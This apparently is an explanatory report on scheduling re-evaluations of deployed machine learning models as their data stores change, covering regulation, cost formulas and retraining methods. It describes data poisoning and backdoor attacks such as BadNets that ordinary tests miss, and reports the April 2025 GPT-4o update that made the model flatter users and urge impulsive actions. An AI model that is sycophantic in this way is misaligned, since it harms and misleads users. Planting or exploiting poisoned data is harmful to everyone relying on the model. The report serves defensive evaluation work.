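# How often to re-evaluate deployed machine learning models as new data enter their data stores

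## What does it mean to re-evaluate a model when its data store changes?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a person. It is deployed once people or other software rely on its outputs, for example to sort incoming mail or answer customers' questions. Many deployed models keep learning from, or reading from, a changing collection of data called a data store. The data store may be a training set, a log of user feedback, or a library of documents that the model searches while it answers (a retrieval store).

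Developers test a model before release, and the result describes the model at that time. As new records enter the data store, some of them change the model's behaviour, and the result becomes outdated. Re-evaluating the model means running a defined set of tests again, either on the deployed system to decide whether to keep using it, or on its planned replacement to decide whether to deploy it. The re-evaluation period is the time between two consecutive re-evaluations.

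Companies have commercial reasons to add new data quickly. *Modyn* (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2023) reports that some companies retrain their models every day, and cites the food delivery platform GrubHub, whose purchase rate rose by 20% when it retrained daily instead of weekly. Data stores also shrink, for instance when a company deletes records for privacy reasons. There is no agreed rule for how often to re-evaluate a model after its data change. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "How often should we be re-evaluating?" among the open questions from those workshops.

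### Monitoring, re-evaluating, retraining and screening

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, which includes evaluation. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of timing. In this report, monitoring means watching the live system as it handles whatever its users send. A re-evaluation tests the system on chosen inputs, usually with known correct answers, and can include inputs that no user has sent yet.

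Correct answers for live traffic usually arrive late, cost money or never arrive, so monitoring teams often watch the inputs instead and look for drift. Drift is change over time in the data a model meets, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and it can happen without an attacker. But a change in the inputs is weak evidence of a change in performance. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted significantly between the earlier and the later part. The expected loss of accuracy was either absent or depended on which dates he compared, so an alarm on the inputs would have correctly detected the shift without showing whether the model had become less accurate.

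Re-evaluating a model, unlike retraining it, leaves the model unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because research on timing mostly concerns retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of poor performance. A retrained model may be worse than the old one, so Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems that deals mainly with predictive models, puts a validation step after training. The team compares the new model with the current one on test data and checks that its accuracy is consistent across segments such as customer regions. It then tests the model online before giving it the full traffic. A team therefore has reason to re-evaluate after every retraining, but a re-evaluation may not lead to retraining.

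Screening happens earlier and checks the records themselves. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) places a filter between the buffer that collects new data and the training step, and the filter discards records whose labels look out of place among similar records. The guide from Google Cloud includes a check at the same point. The pipeline stops if incoming records have the wrong format, but if their statistical properties have changed significantly, the guide recommends retraining so that the model captures the new pattern. Retraining is a sensible response to drift, but it could be the wrong one if somebody planted the new pattern. Screening is also not enough on its own, because large stores hold too many records for anyone to inspect each one thoroughly.

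### How a new record reaches the model's behaviour

How soon a record can matter depends on the route it takes, and the route settles what a re-evaluation period can sensibly count.

New data take effect most slowly when the team retrains from scratch on the whole store. The team starts a new model from random initial values and trains it on everything collected so far. Until that model goes into service, the old one answers every request, and new records have no effect on users. According to Dasari, if retraining starts at time *t*, the new model takes over at *t* + *T*<sub>retrain</sub> + *T*<sub>deploy</sub>, where the last two terms are the training and deployment times. A record that just misses the start has to wait for the next round. With weekly retraining, one day of training and one day of deployment, a record first affects users between two and nine days after it arrives. The model's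 behaviour changes only when a new version goes into service, so it is natural to measure the time between re-evaluations in model updates. Days work equally well if the updates follow a fixed timetable.

Further training on only the new data, often called fine-tuning, also changes the model in steps, but the data used at each step differ. Böther and colleagues' platform lets a team train on all past data, on the data since the last training, or on the data from several earlier rounds. A separate setting determines whether training starts from the previous model or from random values. A model that starts from its predecessor inherits what the predecessor learned, including from records that are no longer in the store. Deleting a bad record therefore keeps it out of the next model trained from scratch, but its influence may remain in successive fine-tuned models.

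In continuous online learning, the model updates after every record, so its behaviour can change between one request and the next. There are no separate versions to count, which makes the number of records the better unit. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from its conversations with users, and it learned offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists Tay as a case of poisoning carried out in practice. Continuous updating also leaves no obvious point at which to check the model. Böther and colleagues call it impractical in production to retrain for each new sample, because each new model has to pass extensive and expensive checks before deployment. A team whose model learns from every record must either skip such checks or run them on snapshots that are already out of date.

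Retrieval lets new data change a model's answers without retraining. The system searches its retrieval store for documents related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Once the search index includes a new document, the next question that matches it can get a different answer, and removing the document can change the answer back just as fast. Counting model updates would miss these changes, since the model may go months without an update while the store changes hourly. The interval between evaluations can instead be measured in time or in the number of documents changed. What to test in a retrieval store, and when, is a separate problem. A product can take in new data by several routes, and an interval that suits the model may then be far too long for the documents.

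### Five ways to set the schedule

Most published scheduling rules are for retraining, but they also apply to re-evaluation with little change. Google Cloud lists five occasions for retraining: on demand, at fixed times, when new data become available, when performance falls, and when the data distribution changes significantly. A slightly different grouping is more convenient for re-evaluation.

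A calendar schedule means re-evaluating the model at fixed intervals, such as every night or every quarter. It is easy to plan and audit, but the interval stays the same whether the data store has gained ten records or a million.

A volume schedule triggers re-evaluation after a set amount of new data has been added. In the worked example in TensorFlow's *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes* (2021), a program checks a storage folder for new test images. When enough have collected, it runs the current model on them and scores the results. The number of images triggers only the evaluation, and the score then determines whether to retrain the model. A volume rule keeps pace with a fast-growing store, but it gives records from a long-trusted supplier the same weight as records from an unknown one.

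An event schedule calls for re-evaluating a model after certain kinds of change, called re-evaluation events, such as a new data source, a large deletion or a model update. Somebody has to list these events beforehand and notice when one occurs, and a change that is not on the list will not trigger a re-evaluation.

A performance schedule acts only after a measured decline, such as an error rate above a fixed limit. If correct answers arrive late, the decline is detected late. Some teams instead measure drift in the inputs, which doesn't require correct answers. Both kinds of limit are hard to set. Dasari tuned one to avoid alarms on one stream of data and found that it could trigger them repeatedly on another. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes the same problem with both fixed timetables and drift limits, since a setting that works in one regime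 can react too often or too rarely in the next.

The last rule is to re-evaluate at every model update, before the new version goes live. This exactly suits a model that is frozen between updates, because new records can't affect it until the next update. Under this rule, tests are as frequent as updates. Google Cloud describes teams that do everything by hand as deploying a new version only a couple of times a year, while a team that retrains nightly would need a test suite light enough to run every night. Teams can also combine rules by setting a maximum time between tests and testing sooner when certain events occur.

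### Data poisoning in two examples

Re-evaluation is also a security matter, because people can change data stores deliberately. Data poisoning means adding or altering records in a data store to change how a model behaves. A record added for this purpose is called a poisoned example. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) traces the first cases to cybersecurity, with attacks on the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

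An attacker can lower a model's general accuracy by corrupting its training labels. For example, if an attacker gets some spam relabelled as legitimate, a spam filter will let more spam through after its next training. Flipping even a small fraction of the labels can do significant damage, according to work reviewed in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary test should show the damage if its labels are correct. But if the team draws its test messages from the log that the attacker corrupted, the filter's errors will count as correct answers. The remedy is a holdout set, which is test data that the team keeps out of training and isolates from the sources that feed the data store.

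A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The standard example is BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, including ones for traffic signs. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then classifies normal images as usual but gives the attacker's label to images with the pattern. A holdout set of unaltered photographs does not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Cinà and colleagues also describe targeted attacks, which cause errors on a few specific inputs and would be missed by a test set without those inputs.

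Two of the four quantities that describe poisoning attacks are the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples in the store, and the poison share, which is their fraction of all examples. With *k* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the share is *k* / (*k* + *n*). Laishram and Phoha added between 25 and 125 poisoned images to 2,500 images of handwritten digits, giving shares of about 1.0% to 4.8%. If the store with 125 poisoned images then gained another 2,500 clean ones, the count would stay the same but the share would fall to 2.4%. Adding clean data therefore weakens the poison if its strength depends on the share, but not if it depends on the count. The share also depends on which data the model trains on. A hundred poisoned examples in a store of a million make up 0.01%, but if they all arrived in the latest batch of 10,000 and the model is fine-tuned on that batch alone, their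 share of its training data is 1%.

The other two quantities concern the trained model. Attack success rate is the fraction of relevant test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants stop signs carrying the trigger to be classified as speed limits, and the model does this for 150 of 200 such pictures, the rate is 75%. Accuracy on clean inputs is the fraction of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor leaves this accuracy high. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can measure both quantities. A team defending a real system usually does not know the trigger, or whether there is one, so passing a test often shows little more than good accuracy on clean inputs.

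### What two passed tests allow one to infer

Suppose a model passed its tests on 1 January and again on 1 March. What can we infer about its performance in February and in April?

An evaluation result applies only to one version of the system and one set of test data. Böther and colleagues arrange results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each period from which the test data come, so each evaluation fills one cell. If a system is evaluated in January and February, and neither the model nor its data store changed in between, the January result also applies in February, apart from random variation if the system can answer the same input differently. If four other versions served users between the two evaluations, neither evaluation tested any of them. Inferring results for the empty cells requires an assumption about how the system's behaviour changes.

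One possible assumption is that the rate being measured moves in only one direction. Suppose a team can measure attack success rate, has set a limit of 5%, and found 2% on 1 January and 3% on 1 March. If the rate only ever rises, it was between 2% and 3% in February, but it could rise steeply by April. The other possible assumption is that the rate can change only so fast. If it can change by at most one percentage point a month, it never exceeded 3.5% between the two tests, and it cannot pass 5% before 1 May. A system measured at *a*, with a limit *L* and a greatest possible change *r* per unit of time, needs its next test within (*L* − *a*) / *r*. The same formula works with *r* per thousand records or per model update, which suits the stepwise routes better.

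Poisoning puts both assumptions in doubt. As clean data enter a store, a poison's effect may be non-monotonic, meaning that it rises over part of a range and falls over another. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, adding clean data weakened the poison in some cases, left it unchanged in others and strengthened it in others. February could therefore have been worse than either test date. April could also differ from March, because poisoned data may be dormant, with no visible effect in the current model until a later change to the data or the model brings it out. In that case, a low rate in March does not rule out a high one after the next update.

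## How often do organisations re-evaluate deployed models now?

Regulators mostly let the organisation that runs a model decide how often to re-evaluate it. They ask the organisation to justify its schedule, and in some cases they hold it to that schedule. Fixed intervals are rare and tend to be based on months or training computation, not new data. The rules describe what organisations should do or have promised to do, which may differ from what they do in practice.

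### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply for authorisation again, which would make frequent retraining impractical. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

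The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out what a plan should contain. The current edition dates from August 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), manufacturers should still state how often updates may occur and what will prompt retraining.

The 2024 text does not prescribe an interval. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, which can be once a year or less, or continuously as the device adapts to new data. The FDA's examples of triggers for retraining are the new data reaching a certain size, drift appearing, and a set time passing. It separately asks what will trigger a performance evaluation and how often the manufacturer expects that to happen. Its examples of these triggers are a retrained model reaching a certain score on its training or tuning data, the test data reaching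 a certain size, and a fixed timetable. The manufacturer chooses among such triggers, so new data alone lead to a re-evaluation only if its plan provides for that.

The guidance is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised the plan, a device that departs from it would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and US law prohibits introducing such a device into interstate commerce. If a planned change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Every release therefore requires a re-evaluation, however often releases come.

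The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on more data. Its plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity, the fraction of real emergencies that the monitor detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

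The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters when updates are frequent. Suppose the permitted loss of sensitivity is two percentage points and every update loses one. Each version would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but after five updates the device would have lost five points. The third update would fail a comparison with the original. A team that only tests each new model against the current one could miss this slow decline, however often it tests.

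In a second version of the example, retraining on more data leaves the monitor's false-alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged but also enables it to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state.

In the guidance, the FDA also asks what controls would prevent or identify the malicious addition or deletion of data intended to affect the model's performance. This question concerns access to the data store. The agency's examples of when to evaluate performance do not include suspected manipulation, though a manufacturer could add it to its plan.

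### Bank models

US banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. From 2011 their main guidance on these models was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve told them to review each model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets no fixed interval for reviews.

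Some of this loosening began in 2025, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats that clarification in its notice of the new rules.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. Validation is the guidance's term for checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limitations. How often banks validate the model after that now depends on its purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, limitations in the data, and practical constraints. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validating it, but should then pay closer attention to its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

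Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the nature of the model, its importance to the bank and "the availability of new data or modeling approaches". For a lending model, new data may include the records of borrowers who have since repaid or defaulted. These records may give the bank a reason to test the model, and they also let it compare the model's predictions with what happened. The guidance does not specify how many new records should prompt a report.

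Many banks buy models from outside suppliers, who may not disclose their code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice to validate these models and monitor their results. But a bank that cannot see the supplier's training data cannot count the records added to it, so it cannot schedule re-evaluations by the volume of new data. It has to re-evaluate on set dates, when it is told about a new version, or in response to measured outcomes.

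The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A bank therefore has to rely on its own risk management for a customer-service chatbot that searches its documents. The OCC says that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

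### The European Union and the frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on the provider's own plan. Its main duties on this point apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on these systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Under Article 15, providers must take appropriate measures against attacks such as data poisoning. The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs. Neither article specifies how many days may pass, or how many records may be added, between tests.

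Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. An FDA predetermined change control plan works similarly. Whether new data lead to another assessment therefore depends largely on how well the provider predicted their effects.

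The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to setting a schedule. This voluntary code helps providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and its risks. They must update the report when events materially undermine their case that the risks are acceptable and, for their own most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions. An update may draw on new tests, but it does not necessarily mean repeating the whole test suite.

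Three frontier developers once published numerical intervals for evaluation, based partly on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a target of one at every sixfold increase and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. All three companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's 2025 version tied evaluations to events, such as a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model.

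The companies chose these intervals to notice when a model might have gained a dangerous ability, and the intervals suit that purpose, but they are poorly suited to a changing data store. Fine-tuning a large model on ten thousand new records adds almost nothing to the total computation, even if some of the records are poisoned. Adding documents to a retrieval store does not change the effective compute at all.

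*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists validating and updating risk models among the open problems. These models estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to a harm, such as a cyberattack, and how severe the harm would be. The EU Code asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for this modelling but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop did not discuss the testing of deployed classifiers.

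One of the two methods they compare is a Bayesian network, which represents a chain of events as linked probabilities. Analysts can revise its estimates whenever new evidence arrives from benchmarks, from experts who try to break the system, or from real incidents. A team could similarly schedule a re-evaluation when it learns something that changes its estimate of the risk. The analogy is limited because a benchmark result is already evidence about a system's behaviour, while the team can learn little about that behaviour from a new record in a data store until somebody tests the model that learned from it.

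### The requirements compared

The table sets out who each rule or policy applies to and whether new data are enough to require a re-evaluation.

| Rule or policy | Who has to follow it | Interval or event | Do new data alone require a re-evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturers with an authorised plan; the guidance itself is not binding | Chosen by the manufacturer; every planned change must pass its tests before release | Only if the plan says so |
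| US bank guidance (Federal Reserve) | No bank is bound; most relevant above $30 billion in assets | Generally before first use, then according to the model and its changes | No, but their availability affects how often a bank monitors |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime; new assessment after a substantial modification | No, unless they lead to a substantial modification |
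| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and after certain events | No |
| Early developer frameworks, 2023–2024 | The company that published each one | Two-, four- or sixfold growth in effective compute; two of the three also counted months of fine-tuning progress | No |

Of the rules in the table, only an FDA plan can require testing after a set amount of new data, and the manufacturer has to propose that amount. New data trigger the other rules only by changing the model, its performance or its risks. This works reasonably well for drift, which tends to show in performance, but less well for a backdoor, which need not affect performance on ordinary inputs.

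Engineering guidance is more specific about what to do with new data. The 2023 edition of Amazon Web Services' Machine Learning Lens, a design guide for the company's cloud customers, covers data poisoning. It advises customers to use trusted sources of training data, look for shifts in the data's distribution and catch harmful model updates before they reach production. It also recommends a plan for rolling back to an earlier version. Like Google Cloud's guide, it calls for testing when the model is updated.

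### Who can reach the training data

Whether a rule should react to new data depends partly on where the data come from. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, just over half of whom had models in production. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and professional groups between April and July 2023, so the results are more than three years old. They also left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about companies that build products on somebody else's chatbot.

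Direct access to training data was uncommon. Of the participants, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. An attacker needs access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs to plant a backdoor and then use it, and only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders both.

Outsiders can also tamper with a closed data store, without access to the company's systems, by altering a public source before the company copies it. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47.1% used nothing from public sources. The groups that Grosse and colleagues report add up to at least 42% who took some of their data from public sources, including about 17% who took more than half. Companies that use public data are exposed to this attack, but the survey did not establish what checks they ran on that data, so we don't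 know how many an attack would have harmed.

The amount of data an attacker could reach also differed from what researchers usually assume. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey answers with 32 papers on backdoors that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. In 20 of these papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. An estimated fewer than 11% of survey participants drew a share in that range from public sources. It was more common to use no public data (30.3% of participants) or some but less than 10% (20.4%). Even these shares overstate what one attacker could alter, since nobody controls every public source that a company uses. Small shares of poisoned data are therefore more realistic, and a re-evaluation schedule that reacts only to large additions of data could miss them.

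Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a third party's model on their own data. A company that does this may also inherit a backdoor from the original model, even if it knows exactly which records it added. A new version of the third party's model is therefore a reason to re-evaluate, even if the company's own data store has not changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The case is relevant here because the updated model had passed its scheduled tests after training on new feedback data, which nobody had deliberately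 corrupted.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, developers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that score highly on a set of reward signals, so the choice and weighting of those signals shape its behaviour.

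The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI did not report testing this explanation by removing the changes one at a time.

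The company's usual checks before release included offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

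None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. With favourable measurements, the company launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was also weak because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward signal. A model trained to get approval would be expected to score well on these ratings whether or not its answers had improved. As with the spam filter tested on messages from a corrupted log, the test data shared an error with the training data, in this case because ordinary users liked being agreed with.

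The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach a very large number of them in those few days.

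OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and block launches over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would let volunteers try some updates before general release, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. These changes affected what the tests measured and which results could stop a launch, but they did not make re-evaluation more frequent, since OpenAI already evaluated every major update before release.

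## How is the interval calculated when the data change but nobody is attacking?

A team that faces no attacker can calculate its re-evaluation interval by weighing the money and staff time that frequent evaluations take against the harm of leaving faults in service for longer. The simplest version of the calculation needs three numbers.

### A basic inspection formula

Suppose a team evaluates its system every *T* days, at a cost of *c* per evaluation, and immediately repairs any fault it finds. A fault might be a batch of wrongly labelled records, or drift that has made the model's answers unreliable. Faults arise at random at an average rate of *λ* per day, and each does harm worth *h* per day until an evaluation finds it.

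Evaluations then cost *c* / *T* per day. The chance that a fault arises during one period is about *λT*, as long as *λT* is small. The fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the period, so it lasts *T* / 2 days on average and does *hT* / 2 of harm. Multiplying the chance by the harm and dividing by the *T* days of the period gives an expected harm of *λhT* / 2 per day. The total is

cost per day ≈ *c* / *T* + *λhT* / 2.

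A longer period makes evaluations cheaper and increases the expected harm. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

*T*\* = √(2*c* / (*λh*)).

For example, suppose an evaluation costs $500, faults arise at a rate of 0.0025 a day (one every 400 days on average), and each fault does $1,000 of harm a day. Then *T*\* = √(1,000 / 2.5) = √400 = 20 days. At that interval, the team spends an average of $25 a day on evaluations and expects $25 a day of harm. The approximation is close because *λT* is only 0.05; the exact figure for expected harm is $24.59 a day.

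The formula assumes that a fault, once present, stays until an evaluation finds it. A late evaluation therefore finds the same faults as an early one would, but after they have done more harm. Wrongly labelled records usually fit this assumption, because the model keeps making the errors it learned from them. Poisoned data whose effect rises and falls may not. The formula also assumes that every evaluation finds every fault, but real tests miss some.

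A delay in getting results doesn't change the best period. If scoring takes a week, every fault lasts a week longer on any schedule, which adds $17.50 a day to the cost in the example. Faster scoring would reduce that cost, but the best period would still be 20 days.

### Counting records or updates

If new records cause the faults, the fault rate depends on how fast the data store grows. Suppose the store in the example gains 1,000 records a day and one record in 400,000 causes a fault. The fault rate is 0.0025 a day, as before, so *T*\* is still 20 days, during which the store gains 20,000 records. If growth rises to 4,000 records a day, the fault rate rises to 0.01 a day and *T*\* falls to 10 days, during which the store gains 40,000 records. Evaluating every 20 days would then be too infrequent, and evaluating every 20,000 records, or every five days, would be too frequent.

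For a model that is frozen between updates, the team must choose which updates to evaluate. Suppose it updates the model every *U* days and each update has a probability *p* of introducing a lasting fault. Evaluating every update before release costs *c* / *U* per day and prevents all the harm. Evaluating every second update halves that cost, but a fault in an unevaluated update stays in service for *U* days, which adds *ph* / 2 per day. Evaluating every update is therefore cheaper if *c* is less than *phU*.

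With weekly updates and the figures above, *p* is 0.0175 and *phU* is $122.50. The $500 evaluation is too expensive to run on every update, and running it on every third update (every 21 days) is cheapest. An automated test suite that found the same faults for less than $122.50 would be worth running every time.

### When performance changes gradually

Performance can also change a little every week instead of failing all at once. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a system's reliability as a hidden quantity that moves at random, with a variance of *q* per week that the firm's own records do not explain. An evaluation reduces the firm's uncertainty about reliability, which then grows by *q* each week. If each unit of uncertainty costs the firm *κ* per week and sampling error is small, the best period is √(2*c* / (*κq*)) weeks. This is the inspection formula with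 *κq* in place of *λh*. The paper traces the reasoning to work from 1956 on how often to sample a factory's output.

They also show that an evaluation has no value if nobody can act on the result. A team that can't repair, retrain or withdraw its model gains nothing by testing it more often.

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. The agent's reliability changed materially even between the three updates the firm logged. Possible reasons include unrecorded configuration changes, a vendor altering a model without renaming it, and a different mix of applicants. Evaluating the agent only at logged updates would not have been enough to follow these changes.

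At the estimated rate of change, the uncertainty took about five weeks to grow as large as the biggest change around any logged update. This estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden movements. It describes how long a result stays informative, whereas the cheapest period also depends on *κ* and *c*.

The rate of critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session, rose and then fell. After adjusting for reviewers and smoothing, Zhang and Esposito estimated it at 2.8% in late March, 6.3% around 9 May and 2.5% on 10 August. Evaluations in March and August alone would have missed the peak. A change in the kinds of jobs may explain part of the rise. Since there was no known attack, the assumption that faults persist can fail through ordinary change too.

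Differences between reviewers made change harder to measure. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the main index. The stricter one joined partway through, and the raw scores showed almost no trend over the whole period, although the adjusted scores rose. A team that estimates *q* or *λ* from past evaluations should keep at least one reviewer throughout, or it may mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the system.

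### Weighing an old model against a new one

Researchers who study retraining weigh its cost against the cost of keeping a stale model, one trained on data that are no longer representative. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) proposed an early method of this kind, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They point out that staleness depends on what users ask as well as on how the data have changed. If an estate agency's customers only ask about mansions, the agency has little reason to retrain when the price of studio flats changes.

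CARA finds the newly labelled records that the old model gets wrong. It weights each error by the record's similarity to current queries, so errors on mansions count for more than errors on studio flats when users are asking about mansions. It then subtracts the same measure for the model's training data. Without this step, CARA might recommend retraining just because users had begun to ask harder questions. The operator has to give the retraining cost in the same units. For example, if training takes five seconds and the operator sets its cost at 150, those five seconds count as much as 150 wrong answers.

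CARA then uses past data to find the lowest-cost setting for one of three rules. The first rule retrains the model when its staleness passes a limit, the second when its accumulated staleness does, and the third at a fixed interval. On one synthetic dataset, the best fixed interval was two batches of data when the retraining cost was at most 50, and ten batches when it was between 50 and 125.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these rules with drift detectors and with an oracle, which finds the cheapest schedule in hindsight. On electricity price data, the simple staleness limit cost about 8% more than the oracle's schedule. ADWIN, a detector that retrains when recent data differ enough from older data, cost 286% more. CARA saved money there by retraining 2.4 times on average instead of 20. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also claim in their abstract that CARA is more accurate than the drift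 detectors, but their averages across retraining costs do not support this. ADWIN was more accurate than every version of CARA on all three real datasets, by at least ten percentage points on forest cover. CARA is therefore useful only if the operator has set the price of retraining sensibly.

### Forecasting from a few past models

CARA needs some of the new data before it can decide, and it can't adjust its settings as further results arrive. Regol and colleagues designed the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) for teams with only a few past models to learn from. They define *pe*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> as the expected error at time *j* of a model trained at time *i*. The cost of a schedule is

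*α* × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the errors at each step).

The ratio *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one step wrong. Suppose each step is a week, in which the model makes 10,000 predictions. If each mistake costs $1 and retraining costs $1,000, *α* is 0.1, so one retraining costs as much as a week with an error rate ten percentage points higher.

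The team can't know the future errors, so UPF forecasts them from the errors of earlier models. It uses a linear regression whose inputs are the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and a measure of how far the inputs have shifted. It also estimates how uncertain each forecast is. At each step it compares the total future cost of retraining with that of keeping the model, and it retrains if retraining has the lower cost. The comparison uses the 95th percentile of each forecast to guard against optimistic forecasts. In a separate test, this gave lower costs than using the median on five of the six datasets.

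Regol and colleagues gave UPF seven past periods, which provided 21 observations, and had it make decisions over the next eight. They compared it with three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity settings, with all three versions of CARA, and with an oracle. The table gives the total cost over a range of values of *α*, so lower is better.

| Dataset | UPF | Best competing method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
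| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 (CARA) | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 (CARA) | 2.230 |
| Genuine and filtered Yelp reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 (CARA) | 0.1275 |
| Critiques of video games | 0.3189 | 0.3202 (CARA) | 0.3170 |
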